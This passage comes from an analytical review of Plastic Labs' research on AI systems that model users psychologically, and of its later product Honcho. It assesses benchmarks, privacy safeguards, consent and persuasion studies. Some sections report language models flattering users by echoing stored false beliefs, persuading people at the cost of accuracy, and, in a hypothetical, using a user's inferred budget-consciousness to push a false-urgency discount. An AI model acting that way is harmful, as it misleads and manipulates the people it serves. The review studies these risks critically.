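Plastic Labs itself moved to a more objective measure in 2025, a multiple-choice test of predicting the next message. The company took 123 snippets from its own team's Discord chats, each with six to ten messages between two people. A model had to pick the real next message from four options, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the three decoys. Each model took the test with only the snippet, with the snippet plus the previous 50 or 100 messages, and with the snippet plus a short personality profile that a smaller model, Llama 3.3 70B, had written from those messages.

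Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, choosing correctly almost 60% of the time with the profile, compared with 25% for guessing. Extra context helped nearly every model, and for most of them the profile worked at least as well as the raw messages. This supports the general idea that an application can predict people better if it keeps a compact description of them. But the profile was an ordinary summary, and no model made predictions or learned from errors to write it, so if anything the result favours the simpler alternative to VoE.

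The top score is also hard to interpret because the winning model had written the decoys. Claude may have recognised its own writing in three of the options and picked the fourth, which requires no insight into the person. Plastic Labs acknowledges this possibility, but argues that Claude's performance is more notable because it had to reject challenging decoys it had written itself. This argument assumes that models are no better at spotting their own text than text by others, which is in doubt. The objection applies less to the gain from context, since the decoys stayed the same. However, a sample of someone's chat messages may mainly help a model distinguish human writing from Claude's.

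The people in the chats came from a team of five to ten who work together, so the results may not carry over to strangers using a tutor. With 123 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, before accounting for the same few people appearing repeatedly. The published error bars don't include this uncertainty. They show only how much scores varied when Plastic Labs shuffled the options over three runs. The lead over guessing is large enough to trust, but small differences between models or types of context could be due to chance. Plastic Labs released the code but kept the chats private, so others can repeat the method only on their own conversations.

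### Citations and replication

Research reviews have mostly repeated the paper's conclusion without examining the experiment. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani et al., 2026) states, in a passage on future research, that Leer and colleagues "demonstrate" that metacognitive prompting can improve theory of mind in language models and reduce prediction error in tutoring. The claim about prediction error restates the paper's title. The claim about theory of mind goes further than the data, because the experiment's only test of theory of mind was GPT-4's ratings of its own predictions.

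In *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025) list the Plastic Labs paper as a benchmark named "BLOOM", although it describes an A/B test of a product. In a footnote, they call its prompting method "less well-known" than Wang and Zhao's method of the same name. They also warn that language models used as judges tend to prefer long answers and their own output, but they don't apply the warning to this paper.

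Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the A/B test as of December 2026. The citations therefore add no evidence for the claim, which still rests on 114 conversations from 2023.

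## How to handle what the system learns about people

Leer and colleagues want psychological data about users because they hope to solve the principal-agent problem. Economists use this term for what can go wrong when one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for them. For example, a homeowner who hires an estate agent wants the highest price, but the agent may earn more by selling quickly and moving on to the next house. The agent also knows the market better, so the homeowner can't easily tell whether advice to accept a low offer is honest.

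Leer and colleagues expect AI agents to do much of the work that people now delegate to others, and argue that each agent must fit the individual it works for. Plastic Labs later made the same case in *Launching Honcho; The Personal Identity Platform for AI*, complaining that most AI products aim only to be palatable to the average user. A model that understood one person well enough could act as that person would, without the usual effort of supervising an agent. At the extreme, Leer and colleagues imagine agents "who are the principals themselves", with no meaningful difference between a person and the AI acting for them.

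A system that understands a user better won't necessarily serve that user's interests. Understanding helps it avoid honest mistakes, such as booking an early flight for someone who hates them, but doesn't remove conflicts of interest. An estate agent who learns that you must move by September can use that knowledge to find you a buyer in time or to press you to take the first poor offer. A commercial chatbot has a similar conflict because it also serves the company that writes its instructions. The prediction loop also gives the system more information about the user, who learns nothing more about the system in return.

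Predicting people well can work against them. A system might predict with near certainty that a man who wants to stop gambling will place a bet tonight, and an agent that copied his behavior exactly would place it for him.

### What the proposed safeguards would stop

Leer and colleagues acknowledge that stored psychological data could lead to privacy invasion, identity theft, manipulation and discrimination. They propose four kinds of protection as future work. An example from the documentation of Honcho, a later Plastic Labs product that builds and stores models of users for other applications, helps illustrate what each would do. A user mentions in one conversation that they are saving for a house and complains in another about the cost of subscriptions. The software concludes that the user is budget-conscious, although nobody has said so.

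Encryption prevents a thief who copies the database from reading that fact without a key. Leer and colleagues call encryption a bare minimum and see strong arguments for letting users own their keys. They also mention splitting a key between the user and the platform so that neither can read the data alone. But the software has to decrypt the fact to use it in a reply, so encryption doesn't stop the model from using it to sell the user something, even if the user supplied the key. For example, if the operator has instructed the model to sell annual plans, the model can tell this particular user that a large discount ends tonight.

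Confidential computing also keeps data encrypted while a computer processes it, inside a protected area of the hardware. This would hide what the system learned about a person from the cloud company that owns the machine and from other software on it. It would have done little for Bloom, which sent its prompts to OpenAI, and Leer and colleagues accept that outside models need further thought. Even if the model ran inside the protected area, it would still receive the operator's sales instruction there.

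Policy-based access control sets rules about which applications may read which facts. A rule could let a tutor see how the user likes to learn but hide the fact about money from a sales assistant. That would block the sales pitch if the operator can't change the rule. Leer and colleagues suggest that language models could help by grouping facts by topic. But a model might file "budget-conscious" under personality instead of money. And an application that can read about the house and the subscriptions can still infer that the user is budget-conscious.

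The paper's last proposal is to use language models as guards that monitor and disguise a user's activity, or destroy unwanted statistical relationships in the data. Such a guard might remove the complaint about subscriptions before any other program could infer anything from it. This would limit what an operator can infer but make the profile less useful. The guard would have to read everything, so the user would need to trust whoever runs it.

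These measures mostly control who can see the data, but manipulation and discrimination often come from people who are allowed to see it. So a builder also needs rules about how the data is used, such as a ban on putting facts about users into sales prompts. A log of which facts entered which prompt would let an outside auditor check that the operator follows these rules.

### Users who know that a model is predicting them

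Leer and colleagues call their data collection "entirely passive", meaning that the software learns from ordinary conversation without questioning the user. They note that their experiment assumed users were unaware of the predictions, and that people may be harder to predict once they know. Plastic Labs had announced publicly that Bloom guessed at learners' mental states, so some users may have known. The paper mentions no consent procedure.

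Meaningful consent requires telling people that the system makes inferences from their chats, not just that it stores them. Someone who agrees to have a remark about subscriptions stored can't foresee that the software will use it to infer something about their finances. People should also be able to see these inferences, reject them and turn the feature off.

A system's predictions could become more or less accurate when users know it is making them. Users may hold back, put on an act or deliberately defy a prediction, but those who can see their stored facts can correct the wrong ones. Leer and colleagues didn't test the effect of this awareness, so their results may not apply to a product that is open about what it does. If awareness lowers accuracy, a company that judges its product by how well it predicts users will have a reason to keep its disclosures vague.

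### Does personal information make AI more persuasive?

The largest experiment found that personalisation made language models only slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the minds of UK adults on 707 political issues. Across three studies, 76,977 participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. Others were trained using this information and nine demographic and political details. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no personalisation method added more than one point.

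For comparison, models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. On this evidence, an operator who wants to change people's political views gains more by improving the prompt than by profiling them.

A much more alarming figure comes from a study in which people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, the odds that they would agree with it more after the debate were 81.7% higher than the odds for human debaters. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites the figure as evidence of "the persuasive power of personalization". *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), in its review of the field, notes that the result compares GPT-4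 with humans. The figure therefore combines the effect of personal information with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person.

Other results conflict on whether tailoring a message makes it more persuasive. *Tailored Truths* (2025) describes one study in which messages targeted by a few demographic traits were 70% more effective than the single best message for everyone, and another in which targeting made GPT-4's messages no more persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised donation appeals raised more than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, so a system that stores false facts about its users may persuade them less than one that stores nothing.

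None of this research tested a psychological profile that a system had built up over months. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports the argument that effective personalisation needs richer information than demographics, such as personality traits or moral values. The prediction loop is meant to collect such information, so the small effect in the political experiments is only partly reassuring.

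In a longer trial, *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to one of three chatbots and had them discuss relationship problems with it for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One chatbot remembered nothing between sessions, one received a summary of the earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a questionnaire. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. But personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. The trial didn't have the chatbots try to persuade anyone, and people may use a commercial assistant for much longer than five days.

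### Stored profiles and sycophancy

A profile can also do harm when nobody intends to manipulate the user. Language models tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, which is called sycophancy, and stored facts about a user give them more to agree with. Suppose a student once wrongly told Bloom that Macbeth was a purely fictional king. If the software stores this as the student's belief, a tutor that later uses the profile may agree with it.

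*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested this kind of case with artificial conversations in which a user expresses a misconception. Across three memory systems and five language models, the models were more sycophantic when they used a memory system than when they read the full chat history. Extracting memories from a conversation increased sycophancy substantially, probably because a short note keeps the user's belief but loses the surrounding discussion, including any correction. The Derive step of the prediction loop is also an extraction step.

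*PersistBench* (2026) shows that a belief stored in memory can trigger sycophancy even when the user doesn't repeat it. Its test questions are about objective matters and don't call for the user's point of view, but the stored profile contains a strong belief, a preference tied to the user's identity, or a claim to expertise. Models often echoed the profile in their answers. The researchers chose false or extreme views for these profiles, so the results don't show how often this happens with ordinary users.

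Deleting all memories would solve the problem but lose their benefits. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can tell when to ignore a memory, limit its influence, update it or use it. A builder could start by storing the user's beliefs about the world separately from their learning preferences, and leaving those beliefs out of prompts for factual questions.

### From the paper to Honcho

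Plastic Labs stopped being an education company soon after the experiment. Plastic Labs (2024) wrote that building Bloom, which thousands of people used over nine months, had convinced it that other developers needed a way to manage the information their applications have about users. *The missing piece of the stack*, its announcement of Honcho, cited the preprint as evidence that the approach improves a model's predictions about individuals.

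The "naive adaptation", which had no prediction step, came out in February 2024, the same week OpenAI announced a test of memory in ChatGPT. Plastic Labs presented the adaptation as an open alternative. Plastic Labs' *Memories for All* (2024) argued that people should own their profiles, carry them between independent agents and have a say in "how they're being reasoned about and why".

Honcho 3 followed in January 2026. According to Plastic Labs' *The Honcho Blog* (2026), the software first records what users explicitly state. A background process called dreaming later draws conclusions from these records and forms hypotheses to test against new messages. Dreaming is the closest link to the 2023 idea, but the announcement describes no attempt to predict the user's next message. Honcho's *Configuration Guide* lists an option, off by default, that looks for surprising observations.

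Honcho's dreaming feature fixes some faults of the 2023 procedure. According to Honcho's documentation, dreaming replaces outdated conclusions, for instance when a user changes jobs. It needs at least two earlier conclusions to infer a habit or personality trait, and it gives each such inference a confidence level. Plastic Labs still calls the feature experimental.

Plastic Labs also wants Honcho to work across applications, so that a new application could use the model of a person that others have already built. This would save users from explaining themselves again, but would also spread mistakes and sensitive inferences. A shop could learn on a user's first visit that they were budget-conscious. In July 2026, Plastic Labs said that combining one person's memory across tools was opt-in and that its plugins stored memory separately by default.

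### Honcho's safeguards compared with the 2023 proposals

In its privacy policy for Honcho, Plastic Labs (2025) promises to encrypt backups and to delete content immediately on request, though the backups last for 90 days. The policy doesn't mention user-held encryption keys or confidential computing. Honcho may send content to outside model providers such as Anthropic and Google. Plastic Labs may also remove identifying details from data and use it to fine-tune models that it doesn't release.

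Honcho has taken access control further than the other proposals. Developers can keep applications in fully separate workspaces, or group conversations into "scopes" that limit what an assistant can recall. In a therapy app, for example, a scope can stop the billing assistant from drawing on clinical sessions. But the boundary depends on where the user said something, not on what it was about. If the user mentions their therapy in a billing chat, the billing assistant can use it. According to Honcho's documentation, developers must handle that problem themselves, so Honcho still lacks the topic-based rules that Leer and colleagues proposed.

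A scope also restricts only the requests that use it. Honcho's *Design Patterns* warns that an ordinary workspace key can read every conversation. Honcho has added a more restricted key that makes the server enforce the boundary, but its hosted service needs separate support for them. When developers run Honcho on their own servers, it doesn't check users' credentials unless they turn authentication on.

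It is unclear whether Honcho's data protection has been independently verified. Plastic Labs' *Honcho Terms of Service* advertises at the top that a company called Delve has verified Honcho under SOC 2, a standard for auditing how companies protect data, but clause 17 states that Honcho is not certified under SOC 2. In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve of fabricating evidence for such audits, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve disputes this and attributes similarities between its reports to standard templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. The allegations concern Delve, not Plastic Labs, but a builder who needs assurance should ask for the audit report and check who carried it out.

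Honcho's terms require developers who use it to tell users how the service processes their information and to obtain any necessary consent. Yet Honcho models each user unless the developer switches this off. Developers can list the conclusions about a person and delete them one by one, but users can do so only if the developer builds that feature for them.
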